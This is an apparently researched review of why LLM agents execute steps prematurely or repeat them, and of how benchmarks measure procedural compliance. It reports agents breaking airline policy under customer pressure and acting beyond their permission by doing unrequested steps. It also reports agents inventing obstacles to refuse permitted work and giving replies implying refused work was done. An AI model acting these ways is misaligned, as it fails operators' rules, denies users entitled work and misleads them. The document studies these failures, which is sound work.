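Reinforcement learning could produce the same haste even when it doesn't use anyone's preferences. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures how often models decline to answer questions that have no good answer, and it compared versions of an open model, Tülu, from successive stages of training. Training after the initial stage of learning from text taught models to decline in some kinds of cases. But Tülu became worse at declining after a later stage, reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and the model earns points for correct ones. Models trained to reason at length were also worse at declining than comparable ordinary models.

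This is the strongest alternative to the helpfulness explanation because it identifies a particular stage of training, one that rewards correctness rather than user satisfaction. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that clear-cut rewards make models handle uncertain questions badly. Declining to answer a question is also different from holding off on a booking.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) explains how such rewards could encourage early answers in particular. If only a correct answer earns points, waiting earns nothing, so the model has an incentive to attempt a full solution at every turn. To counter this, the paper adds a reward for holding back.

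The effect can also appear in tool use. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a model that called tools often before it had learned to use them well. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only the final result, which amplified this habit until training collapsed. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers to reach a target. Some versions stopped showing any reasoning and wrote only the final equation. These models also skipped steps, but nobody had required them to complete those steps before answering.

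Rewarding results need not teach a model to skip steps, as long as skipping them forfeits the reward. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards the model only for a correct final answer and lets it question the user first. When information is missing, a direct guess usually fails, so the model learns to ask. An MRI booking assistant rewarded for every confirmed slot would learn to book unscreened patients, but it would learn to check the patient's record first if only bookings with a completed screening earned points.

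Rewards can also discourage questions by accident. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask programmers fewer and better questions, partly by penalising poor ones. In one case, the trained model asked no questions. According to the paper, silence had become safer than asking a question that might lose points.

### Models that hold back too much

A model can be too cautious in one conversation and too hasty in another. In Basta and colleagues' tests, Ministral 3 8B wrongly refused many verified customers but also made some unauthorised changes. Refusals of proper requests therefore don't rule out the possibility that helpfulness training makes models eager to act. Developers also train models to avoid harm, which could produce those refusals.

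Refusals are evidence against the idea that eagerness is a fixed result of training models to assist people, because developers can increase or reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how many points a small model earned for saying "I don't know". With more points, the model replaced more of its wrong answers with admissions of ignorance, but it also gave fewer correct answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that two models trained to abstain attempted only about 43% of the questions they could have answered from the material available, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since the training in *Abstain-R1* (2026) improved both abstention and accuracy.

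### Comparing versions of one model

The missing experiment would give the same MRI tasks, with the same records, rules and booking function, to versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training. In half the tasks a patient would ask for a Thursday scan before completing the screening, and in the other half nobody would ask for a booking. If the model began to book unscreened patients after preference training, and only when they asked, helpfulness training would be the likely cause. If the change came after reinforcement learning on completed tasks, that stage would be the likely cause. The researchers would also need to ask each version whether the screening was complete, because an early version might book the scan after misreading the record.

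Developers already make such comparisons for other behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tracks how one large model's use of a computer's command line changed during training. After an early stage, the agent got stuck in a loop in 12.9% of trials, often resending the same commands without waiting for the computer to respond. With further training, the agent learned to wait. Waiting made up less than 5% of its repeated commands at the early stage and nearly all of them in the released model, while its success rate rose from 37.8% to 70.2%.

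## Losing track of the task, or disregarding it

Training can explain a skipped step only if the model had what it needed to get the step right. At the MRI clinic, perhaps nobody told the assistant about the screening rule, or perhaps the assistant lost track of what the patient had done. Researchers can separate these explanations by supplying one missing piece at a time, because each explanation predicts a different result:

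| Explanation | At the clinic | Result it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The model never had the rule | The system prompt doesn't mention the screening | Adding the rule stops the bookings |
| It never had the relevant fact | The rule is there, but the assistant can't see screening records | The rule alone is not enough, and showing the record stops the bookings |
| It doesn't know the right order | The prompt lists the steps without their prerequisites, and the model guesses wrongly | Stating each prerequisite removes the errors |
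| It loses track of the task state | It read the record 20 messages ago and now treats the screening as done | An accurate, current checklist removes the errors |
| It has all of this and acts anyway | The rule and the unfinished screening are both in view, and it books Thursday | The errors continue with the checklist in view |

Over-helpfulness is only one version of the last explanation. A model can also overlook the unfinished screening even when it is in its context, or misunderstand what the rule requires. Comparing the same task with and without a booking request would help to distinguish these causes.

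### Rules and facts the model never had

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models with email and file-sharing tools on requests that looked harmless. In one, a user asks the assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is only for managers and the personnel department, but neither its title, "Team Reference Sheet", nor the tools' output shows this.

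The models broke a rule in 286 of 300 runs (60 risky requests for each model). When the researchers added the organisation's general rules to the system prompt, violations fell to 122. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 54 violations to 15, while GPT-5.4 nano only went from 59 to 51.

So a missing rule can cause many violations. But the remaining 122 don't show that the models disregarded the rules, because the models still couldn't see which files were restricted or which contacts had left the company. A clinic would create the same problem if it told its assistant not to book before the screening but gave it no access to the screening records. A program with access to the hidden facts agreed with human reviewers on 93% of the original runs, compared with 69% for one that searched only the visible text.

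The system prompt also told every model to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. Wu and Gong accept that this probably increased the violations. For the harmless requests in the test, their tables count only broken rules, so they don't show whether the models given the rules also refused more requests they should have carried out. The rules were about who may receive information, not the order of steps.

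### Knowing the right order

A model might also misplace a step because it doesn't know where the step belongs. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, shuffled the steps of 1,700 recipes and asked four models to restore the order. The best, GPT-4o mini, put 64% of the steps in the right position. It scored 0.90 on Kendall's τ, which compares steps in pairs:

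τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In this formula, n is the number of steps, C is the number of pairs of steps in the right relative order, and D is the number in the wrong order. A score of 0.90 means that 95% of the pairs were in the right order. If a model swaps two neighbouring steps in a six-step recipe, four of the six steps are in the right position, but 14 of the 15 pairs are in the right order. A prerequisite specifies the order of two steps, so the second measure is closer to what a clinic needs.

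GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 73% on six-step recipes to 56% on eight-step ones. All four models also did worse when the shuffling moved the steps further from their original places. But these models were small and are now old.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, restoring the exact order of 63.0% of the procedures. The best score fell to 33.1% for procedures with nine or more steps.

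This test is stricter, because one misplaced step fails the whole procedure and a different order that works equally well also counts as wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote complete procedures itself, an automated judge that allowed for valid alternatives found no critical failure in 92.1% of them. In a sample of 200 reference procedures, a majority of the human reviewers judged the procedure correct in only 81.5% of cases.

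Models therefore can't always infer the order of a long procedure from general knowledge, so a developer who leaves out the prerequisites is taking a risk. But neither study shows what happens when the instructions include every prerequisite, as the MRI clinic's do.

### Four ways to give an agent the task state

The paper that comes closest to separating the remaining explanations is *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, in which Zhang and colleagues formalised task state. In most of its 44-turn projects, the agent handles a procurement task, such as buying equipment, and the user asks for the steps out of order. The instructions state every prerequisite and warn that some may differ from what the agent would normally assume. For example, the agent must set up a budget code before it signs the service agreement. Its errors are therefore unlikely to come from not knowing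 the rules or the required order.

The agent's instructions are to perform each step once and to repeat it only if the user explicitly orders that. Each project contains several planted difficulties. The user makes two premature requests, twice asks again for a finished step without ordering a repeat, and once explicitly orders a step redone. Midway through, he changes some of the prerequisites and cancels one step, and he later asks about the cancelled step's status.

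Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the task state in four ways:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the instructions and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** software adds an accurate list of every step and its status to each of the user's messages.
- **Instruction:** software works out which step the user means and adds one line, for example that the step is blocked, what is missing, and that the agent must not perform it.
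- **Gate:** the agent gets the same instruction, and software also refuses to record a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done.

These are the shares of ten-step projects that the agents completed without a single error:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
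| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The low scores partly reflect the strict scoring. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly, but each project had 16 scored turns. The scores with the gate reflect the gate more than the agent, since an agent that tried to carry out every request, whatever its status, would have completed 99% of the projects with the gate in place.

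Without reasoning, both models scored far lower with the checklist than with the gate. The scores should have been close if loss of state were the whole problem. The number of steps also made little difference. With the transcript, Qwen3-235B completed 34% of five-step projects and 42% of eighteen-step ones, so its difficulty wasn't simply having too many steps to track.

But the main scoring exaggerates the checklist's failure. An agent carries out a step by writing that step's receipt. If the agent refuses the step but quotes the receipt ("this step is cancelled, so I won't do it", followed by the receipt line), the scoring still counts the step as done. When Zhang and colleagues treated such lines as quotations, the checklist score rose from 55% to 79% and the transcript score from 38% to 50%, while the gate score stayed at 98%.

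They also tested agents that had lost their record of the task. In one condition, the agent had only the instructions, the last two exchanges and the results of a memory search. It completed at most two of 128 projects, mostly because it failed to do steps that were due. Adding the search results to the full conversation raised success to 67%. An agent that has lost track of its task may therefore leave work undone more often than it acts too early.

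In another condition, the agent kept its own unverified list of completed steps. It completed 70% of projects, more than with the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status down influences a model more than reading it. But the agent still repeated a finished step 26 times when asked for it, and in 24 of those cases its own list already marked the step as done.

The test covers only two fields, procurement and software releases, and the user follows a script and never argues. On the software releases, the checklist didn't help (44%, against 48% for the transcript), while the gate still reached 93%. The main results come from only two open models. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's own service on only 32 projects per condition.

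### How often agents acted too early

Zhang and colleagues sort the agents' errors into six types. The figures below are for Qwen3-235B without reasoning on ten-step projects, in an earlier version of the test that didn't state that each step should happen only once. Except in the last row, each figure shows how often the agent made that error, as a share of the turns on which it could have.

| Error | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction |
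|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a finished step | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| Carries out a cancelled step | 28% | 24% | 9% |
| Carries out a blocked step (premature execution) | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Leaves out a step that was due | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses a repeat the user ordered | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Does a step other than the one requested | 9 in 128 projects | 22 in 128 projects | 1 in 128 projects |

Premature executions were a minority of the failures. In the later version, which did state the rule about repeats, the agent with the transcript repeated 70 finished steps in 128 projects, carried out 37 cancelled ones and left out 35 that were due. It also carried out 31 blocked steps, which made up 18% of all these errors. The 38% success rate is therefore mostly evidence of mistakes other than skipping prerequisites.

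The premature executions still matter here because their count stayed at 31 under the more lenient scoring, while the count for cancelled steps fell from 37 to zero. The checklist also did little to prevent them in larger projects. In projects with 15 or 18 steps, the agent acted on 5% to 7% of premature requests with the transcript and 6% to 8% with the checklist.

The instruction tests more directly whether an agent will act on a blocked step when it has all the information it needs. Software told Qwen3-235B that a step was blocked, named the missing prerequisites and told it not to proceed. On ten-step projects, Qwen carried out the step anyway 13 times out of 263, and 21 times out of 270 with reasoning turned on. DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so in 146 attempts on fifteen-step projects. Some of the responses counted as violations by Qwen may have been refusals that quoted a receipt line.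 Outright disobedience happens, but it is fairly rare when the instruction is this specific.

### Why agents repeat finished steps

In one project, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15. Five turns later, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but didn't tell it to redo anything. The agent with the checklist noted that the step was already done, wrote that it would proceed, and recorded the step again.

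Zhang and colleagues call this problem the *fresh-order hazard*. An agent treats a new request for a finished step as a new order, confirms that the prerequisites are met, and does the work again without asking whether the user still needs it. For example, if a patient who already has an MRI slot writes, "Can you sort out my scan?", an assistant might book a second one. Checking prerequisites wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the referral and the screening would both be in order.

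To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues returned to 248 points in the recorded conversations where the user had asked for a finished step. They changed one detail and had Qwen3-235B reply again several times. They did the same at 100 points in a version of the test where the agent carried out steps by calling tools instead of writing receipt lines.

| What the researchers changed | Repeated the step, receipt lines | Repeated the step, tool calls |
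|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 9% |
| The user only asks where the step stands | 16% | 0% |
| The user's message includes the checklist | 10% | 2% |
| The system prompt includes the checklist | 21% | 9% |
| The user's message includes an instruction not to redo the step | 1% | 0% |
| The system prompt includes that instruction | 9% | 4% |
| The agent's earlier reply confirms the work in prose, without a receipt | 36% | 8% |
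| The agent's earlier reply is missing | 79% | 13% |

The agent relied heavily on its own earlier receipt to know that it had done a step. Without the receipt, it repeated the step in 79% of cases, so losing the record does cause repeats. Repeats also occurred with the record intact, and the checklist prevented about half of these. A checklist with the same facts had no effect when it was in the system prompt.

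When the agent always gave its most likely reply, it repeated a step at 52 of the 248 points. In 42 of those replies, it didn't mention that the step was already done. This looks more like overlooking a fact than ignoring it to please the user. Eagerness also doesn't easily explain the repeats after a status question, since the user hadn't asked for any work.

Qwen3.6-35B appeared to disregard the state more openly. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it wrote that the step was finished and that it would not record it again, then wrote the receipt line anyway. Some agents in AgentAbstain also described an obstacle and carried on, but here the pattern came mostly from the receipt-line format. When this model had to carry out a step with a tool call, it repeated finished steps only 2% of the time.

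### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before each turn helped most when the instructions stated that each step could be executed only once, since models can't reliably infer an unstated rule by reasoning. In the earlier version of the test, which lacked this rule, Qwen3-235B completed 27% of ten-step projects without reasoning and 29% with it. In the later version, which included it, the figures were 38% and 80%. The later version also moved some of the planted requests, but this accounted for only three points of the improvement without reasoning.

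DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the same pattern. With reasoning, it completed 16 of 32 projects when the rule was missing and all 32 when it was included. Without reasoning, the rule raised its score only from 4 to 11. But on the original schedule of requests, also without the rule, reasoning lowered its success rate from 69% to 38%.

Reasoning didn't always reduce premature execution much either. In ten-step projects with the rule, it cut the number of blocked steps Qwen3-235B carried out from 31 to 5. In fifteen-step projects with more prerequisites, that number fell only from 22 to 19, while the number of due steps the model left out rose from 24 to 32.

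Some of those omissions happened because the reasoning agent invented obstacles. Behind the gate, it sometimes refused a step the software had told it to perform. In nine cases, it cited a nonexistent clause saying that the project had been terminated. In five-step projects, it did worse with the checklist than with the transcript (68% versus 77%), and it refused 23 repeats that the user had properly ordered. Developers who turn on reasoning to prevent hasty actions should also test whether the agent still does what it is allowed to do.

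### Doing the earlier steps unasked

The version with tool calls is closer to how an MRI assistant works, and its most common error is different. Each of the 18 possible steps was a tool that changed a file, and the agents worked on 50 ten-step projects in each condition.

With the transcript, Qwen3.6-35B completed 52% of the projects. It carried out a blocked step on 49 turns and repeated a finished one on only 7. It carried out about as many blocked steps with the checklist (51), but only 18 with the instruction. Qwen3-235B carried out a blocked step on 32 turns with the transcript, 20 with the checklist and 2 with the instruction.

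Since the checklist was accurate, forgetting the status of a step can't explain the remaining errors. The agents usually complied when software told them what that status meant for the current request. An agent determined to satisfy the user would have had the same reason to ignore that instruction as to ignore the checklist. So the agents more likely failed to work out what the checklist implied, although a direct instruction may also just be harder to ignore.

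The gate allowed some premature executions too. When the user asked Qwen3.6-35B for a blocked step, the agent sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites itself and then the requested step, all in one turn. The gate checked each call as it came, and it allowed the requested step because the prerequisites were done by then. All 15 premature executions with the gate in place happened this way, along with 21 steps that the user hadn't requested.

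These 15 cases count as premature because the step was blocked when the user asked for it. The agent exceeded its permission, since its instructions told it to perform steps only on request, but it didn't skip any steps. An MRI assistant that did the same might request a missing referral without asking the patient first, which some patients would welcome.

This behaviour suggests over-helpfulness more than the repeated steps do, because the agent does extra work to reach what the user asked for. But the agent may also have read a request for a step as permission to do whatever that step required, which would be reasonable in many workplaces. When Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't requested, both kinds of error disappeared and success rose from 88% to 96%. They don't say how many of the 49 premature executions with the transcript followed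 the same pattern, so it is unclear how often the agent actually skipped a prerequisite.

### Under pressure from a customer

The procurement user never pushes the agent to break a rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested the gate on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer may argue. The agent model turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules, and software checked each attempted change to a booking against them. In every condition, the agent's system prompt included the full policy.

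| Condition, Qwen3-235B | Tasks passed | Changes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 39% | 26 |
| Software shows which rules apply | 52% | 4 |
| Software warns once, but the agent may repeat the call | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The software returned the forbidden call with a warning that included the rule, the reason, and a notice that it would execute the same call if the agent sent it again. It issued 30 warnings, and the agent repeated the call after nine of them. Eight of those repeated calls still broke the rule. In most cases, a reminder was enough, which suggests that the agent had overlooked or misapplied the policy.

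The other eight are much better evidence of disregard. They typically happened when the simulated customer applied pressure. In one task, the agent acknowledged that a reservation didn't meet the cancellation policy, mentioned a verbal assurance from a colleague, and wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". It had the rule, the relevant facts and a fresh warning, but it put the customer's wishes first. The MRI clinic would fear the same behaviour from an assistant if a patient claimed that a colleague had waived her screening.

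Even so, these are eight cases from one model in 100 conversations. The study didn't test the same reservation with a customer who didn't push, so it can't show that the pressure caused the decision. The rules were also more about which changes the airline allows, such as cancellations without insurance, than about the order of steps.

The gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of this model's conversations contained a violation that the rules could catch, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong details, such as the wrong flight or payment method, in changes that the policy allowed.

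### What the gate costs

A gate needs correct information about the task. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the task record, Qwen3-235B's success rate on fifteen-step projects fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with about six. Wrongly marking a step as done was especially harmful. At the two lowest error rates, every project with only that error failed. The agent usually obeyed the false instruction and skipped the step, so a more obedient agent would not prevent these failures.

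The gate also depends on the software recognising which step the user means. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the software still identified the right step about 98% of the time. But success dropped from 100% to 78% behind the gate, and from 92% to 58% with the instruction alone. The agent with only the transcript was unaffected. Nearly all the confusion came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the software took for a different purchase. Some requests could refer to either of two steps that were ready. The agent should have asked which one the user meant, but behind the gate it picked one in 32 of 111 cases.

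On PM-Bench, a separate test of whether agents act at the right moment during a simulated week, the hard part is recognising the cue to act. Scores combine how many due tasks the agent picks and how many of its picks are due, with a maximum of 1. Qwen3-235B scored highest with the checklist, at 0.77, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 with two kinds of gate and 0.67 with the transcript. Qwen3.6-35B scored lower with a gate that relied on a model's judgement of what was due (0.55) than with no gate (0.63). That gate refused about 22 choices in each run, of which about 17 were right.

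The gate can also leave the user thinking that refused work was done. In one set of fifteen-step projects, it refused 86 steps that Qwen3.6-35B tried to record, and in 70 cases the agent's message still read as if the work were done. The agent was shown the refusal only on the next turn. When it was shown the refusal immediately and could rewrite its reply, none of the 89 refused turns ended with a message that read that way.

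The amount of computation is less of a concern. Agents behind the gate wrote shorter replies, which kept the conversation shorter, so in ten-step projects they processed 8% less text than with the transcript alone. The checklist increased the amount by 34%, because a new copy was added to the conversation at every turn. The software's own calls to a model added back no more than the gate saved.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate show the user which step it has matched to the request, and prompt the user to clarify when it can't determine the step. If the software misread a patient's message at the clinic, she could then correct the mistake before the assistant turned her away.

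## How skipped steps are measured

Two patients ask a clinic's AI assistant for an MRI scan on Thursday. The assistant completes the first patient's safety screening and then books her slot. It books the second patient's slot immediately and asks the screening questions afterwards. Neither patient has an implant, so both conversations end with a completed screening and a slot on Thursday.

*Outcome scoring* depends only on a conversation's final state, so both conversations pass. *Process scoring* depends on whether the assistant took the required steps in the required order, so the second conversation fails, because the assistant booked the slot without knowing whether the patient had a pacemaker. The difference matters even though nobody was harmed, since the assistant would presumably have made the same booking for a patient who had one.

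### Scoring two logs by hand

The clinic's software can log each step as it happens:

| Entry | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | referral found | referral found |
| 2 | screening completed | slot booked |
| 3 | slot booked | screening completed |

A *precedence rule* forbids one event until another has happened. The clinic's rule is that no booking may come before a completed screening. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the entries in a log, the log passes when:

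for every j with eⱼ = "slot booked", there is some i < j with eᵢ = "screening completed".

In the first log, the screening is entry 2 and the booking is entry 3, so the log passes. The second log fails because only the referral comes before the booking at entry 2, and the later screening at entry 3 doesn't change the result.

A program can check this quickly, but someone has to define the events carefully. "Screening completed" shouldn't include a questionnaire the patient only opened, and the screening has to belong to the patient who gets the slot. If she reopens it to mention a cochlear implant, only a later completion should count.

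A log with no bookings automatically passes a check on the order of steps, so an assistant that turned every patient away would score perfectly. Tests that check the order therefore usually check the outcome too.

Outcome scoring can catch some skipped steps. If the second patient had a pacemaker, the correct final state would contain no booking, so the assistant would fail the test unless it cancelled the booking in time. An outcome test can therefore expose an assistant that skips the screening, as long as enough of the simulated patients should be screened out. If nearly all of them are fit to be scanned, the assistant will look reliable.

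### Errors in long conversations

Suppose an assistant responds correctly to 95% of out-of-order requests. If its errors are independent, the share of conversations without an error is 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of such requests. That is about 77% for five requests and 60% for ten.

A model's errors may not be independent from turn to turn. In Zhang and colleagues' ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 91% of turns. If its errors had been independent, about 22% of projects would have had no mistakes. The actual figure was 38%, so the errors must have clustered in some of the projects.

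A score that gives partial credit can hide how few conversations are free of errors. *STAGE* (2026) tested three models on procedures for handling disputes. On the long procedures, agents using the baseline method satisfied 45.6% to 70.2% of the dependencies between steps, depending on the model. None of the three models completed a long procedure without breaking a requirement. A developer might use the partial-credit score to see whether an agent is improving, but a clinic deciding whether to deploy one needs to know how often it completes a conversation without errors.

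### From recorded conversations to live tests

Older datasets recorded people following a procedure. In STAR (2020), the people playing the assistant worked from flow charts, and in ABCD (2021), they followed a retailer's guidelines. Researchers could show a model part of a conversation and compare its next step with the one the person took. This tests one decision at a time, always in a conversation that a person has conducted, so it can't measure what the model does after its own mistake.

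ToolSandbox (2024) gives models working tools that have hidden dependencies. For example, a user might ask an agent to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off, and the agent has to discover this and turn the service on first. If the agent skips that step, the message tool returns an error. The MRI booking function returns no error when a required step is skipped, because the rule exists only in the clinic's policy.

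τ-bench and τ²-Bench, which also lets the simulated customer use tools, are both scored mainly on the outcome, meaning the final records and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CXBENCH* that τ-bench's creators acknowledged the weakness of this approach, because an agent could process a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still produce the correct final records.

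A low score on such a test is also hard to interpret. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share first place with 56%. Both models date from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. They also don't show how many of the failed tasks involved a skipped check rather than another error, such as the wrong flight.

Later tests examine the path as well as the result, but they disagree about what counts as a correct path.

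### SOPBench

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of SOPBench, which had 663 tasks in five fields, including banking and healthcare. The later version, *SOPBench*, has more than 900 tasks in seven fields.

Each task has two parallel systems with the same tools and records. In one, program code enforces the conditions for every action. In the other, the agent has only a written description of the conditions and can do as it likes. The test then applies three checks:

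- whether the agent took any action when the code would have blocked it
- whether its final records match those of the program
- whether it carried out the required verification steps before each action

The third check uses a graph that links each action to the verifications it depends on. Li and colleagues included it because an agent can guess correctly. Suppose the MRI patient has completed her screening, and the assistant books her without opening the record. The booking is valid and breaks no condition, but the assistant fails the third check because it didn't verify the screening first. In their tests of the first version, missing or misordered verifications were the most common kind of error.

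The graph allows for alternatives. For example, a customer at a motor vehicle office can prove her identity with either a password or a social security number, and the agent needs to check only one. The agent must verify other conditions in a particular order.

The researchers create tasks by varying which conditions are met. For example, booking a driving test requires the customer to be old enough, to be eligible for the test and to choose a valid time. These conditions can be met or unmet in eight combinations, only one of which allows the booking. A language model writes a request and a set of records to fit a given combination. An agent that never checks the conditions will therefore make many bookings it shouldn't.

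The newest results come from *Compile, Then Page*, in which Yu and colleagues tested six models on 125 of the banking tasks. These are the scores with SOPBench's own wording of the rules in the prompt:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% |

In 86 of these tasks, the agent should refuse because a condition isn't met. If scoring depended only on whether the action took place, an agent that refused every request would pass 69% of the tasks, almost as many as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's score doesn't come from refusing everything, since it handled 68.6% of the refusal tasks and 74.4% of the others correctly. AgentAbstain keeps agents from scoring well by always refusing, because it gives credit only when an agent gets both halves of a pair right.

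A model's score depends heavily on the software around it. Qwen2.5-7B passes about 5.6% of the banking tasks on SOPBench's official leaderboard, after adjusting for tasks that the newer study left out, but it passed 65.6% in that study's set-up. The two set-ups differ in the simulated customer, the number of turns allowed and the program that runs the agent, among other things.

Yu and colleagues removed nine banking tasks that nobody had passed, and confirmed that defects in the simulated bank caused some of these failures. If all nine count as failures, DeepSeek's score drops to 65.7%.

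The check on the sequence of calls can be too strict. In another condition, software showed the model only the part of the procedure it was working on. GPT-4o mini failed 64 tasks in that condition, but in 19 of them it reached the right final state, broke no rule, and failed only because its sequence of calls was wrong. This model often kept checking after it had completed the action, which wastes time but doesn't skip a step. An MRI assistant would be doing the same if it reopened the screening record after making a valid booking.

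### JourneyBench

*Beyond IVR* introduced JourneyBench, which has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. A language model drafted each procedure as a graph of tasks, and five contact-centre workers reviewed the ten drafts. They unanimously accepted four, and the researchers used three of those.

A program then lists every path through a graph. GPT-4o plays a customer told to follow one of these paths, and the tools return prepared answers that lead the agent along it. In some conversations a tool fails, and in others the customer doesn't have a detail the agent needs.

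The main measure is the *User Journey Coverage Score*. If the agent's sequence of tool calls matches the expected sequence exactly, its score for the conversation is:

number of correct details in the calls ÷ number of expected details.

Otherwise it gets zero. The final score is the average over all conversations.

Suppose the MRI assistant should look up the referral, open the screening record and book a slot. The first two calls each need the patient's number, and the third needs her number and a day, for a total of four details. An assistant that makes all three calls in order but books the wrong day scores 0.75. An assistant that books before opening the screening record scores zero. So does one that opens the screening record before looking up the referral, even though the clinic accepts either order and the precedence rule would pass it.

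These are the scores for agents with the whole procedure in one prompt:

| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | The customer lacks a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 |

All of these models date from 2024. GPT-4o's score falls by almost two-thirds when the customer can't supply a required detail. The researchers read the low-scoring conversations and found that agents given the whole procedure in one prompt often carried on after a tool had failed or without information they needed. But a skipped step, an extra step and a harmless change of order all score zero, so the score doesn't show how much of the fall came from skipping.

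### SAGE

*SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 models on six kinds of customer service. It also turns each written procedure into a graph, but scores individual turns of the conversation instead of the whole path.

At each scored turn, the agent has to classify the customer's situation, state the path it plans to follow, choose an action and write a reply. Three language models vote on the correct classification. A program feeds the winning answer and the system's records into the graph to work out the correct path and action. The agent's score for following the procedure is:

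0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action.

This makes up 80% of the score for the turn, and the quality of the reply makes up the rest.

The path score is |p ∩ p\*| / |p\*|, where p is the set of steps in the agent's path and p\* is the set in the correct one. It measures the share of correct steps the agent included, regardless of their order. If the correct path is referral, screening, booking, and the agent plans referral, booking, screening, it still scores three out of three.

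The action score could still reflect the mistake, since the correct action at that turn would be to screen the patient. But it makes up only 16% of the total (0.2 × 0.8), so an agent could book an unscreened patient, do everything else correctly and score 84%. An agent could therefore have a high average on SAGE despite frequent premature execution, and a clinic would have to look at the action scores separately.

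SAGE found that models often classified the customer's situation correctly and then chose the wrong next step. They also stayed polite under hostile treatment while their decisions got worse, so a clinic that judged its assistant by its tone could miss the problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than several GPT-4-class models. SAGE also tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since succeeded the ones it tested.

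### CXBench and false passes

CXBench has 120 tasks, 20 in each of six regulated fields. In one task, a customer tells her bank that a cash machine gave her only $60 but took $100 from her account. The bank requires her to confirm the complaint in writing, and under US rules it must tell her this and give her the address. An agent that skips this step can file the same complaint as one that tells her, but the customer may then never send the confirmation.

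The researchers drew up 53 such obligations, each linked to a regulation and to the evidence that would show compliance. Fixed rules check the order of events, the agent's permissions and whether the details it submitted match those the customer confirmed. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges requirements about wording, such as a ban on promising a particular result. The agent must pass both kinds of check. A *false pass* is a run that reaches the correct outcome but doesn't follow the required process.

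| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the correct outcome, and 466 of those were false passes. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash tie for first when only outcomes are scored. DeepSeek falls behind GPT-5.4 when process is also scored, although GPT-5.4 had a much lower outcome score. With 120 runs per model, though, most differences between models are too small to be reliable.

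The 80% false-pass rate doesn't mean that agents took steps in the wrong order 80% of the time. In 329 of the 466 false passes, only the language model found a fault. The other 137, or 24% of the runs with a correct outcome, broke at least one fixed rule. That 24% is closer to a measure of skipped and misordered steps, although the fixed rules also cover permissions and matching details.

One rule about order accounts for 47 of those 137 runs. In the insurance tasks, the agent must read a summary of the customer's policy before checking whether the person reporting a claim is authorized to do so. This is an operator's rule, like the clinic's rule about booking. The researchers took it from insurers' working procedures, and the regulations they cite don't explicitly require it.

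In the standard version of the test, the agent drafts the complaint, and the software submits it once the customer confirms. Because the agent can't submit anything itself, the test can't measure whether it would submit a complaint without confirmation. This kind of premature execution may be the most serious mistake an agent could make.

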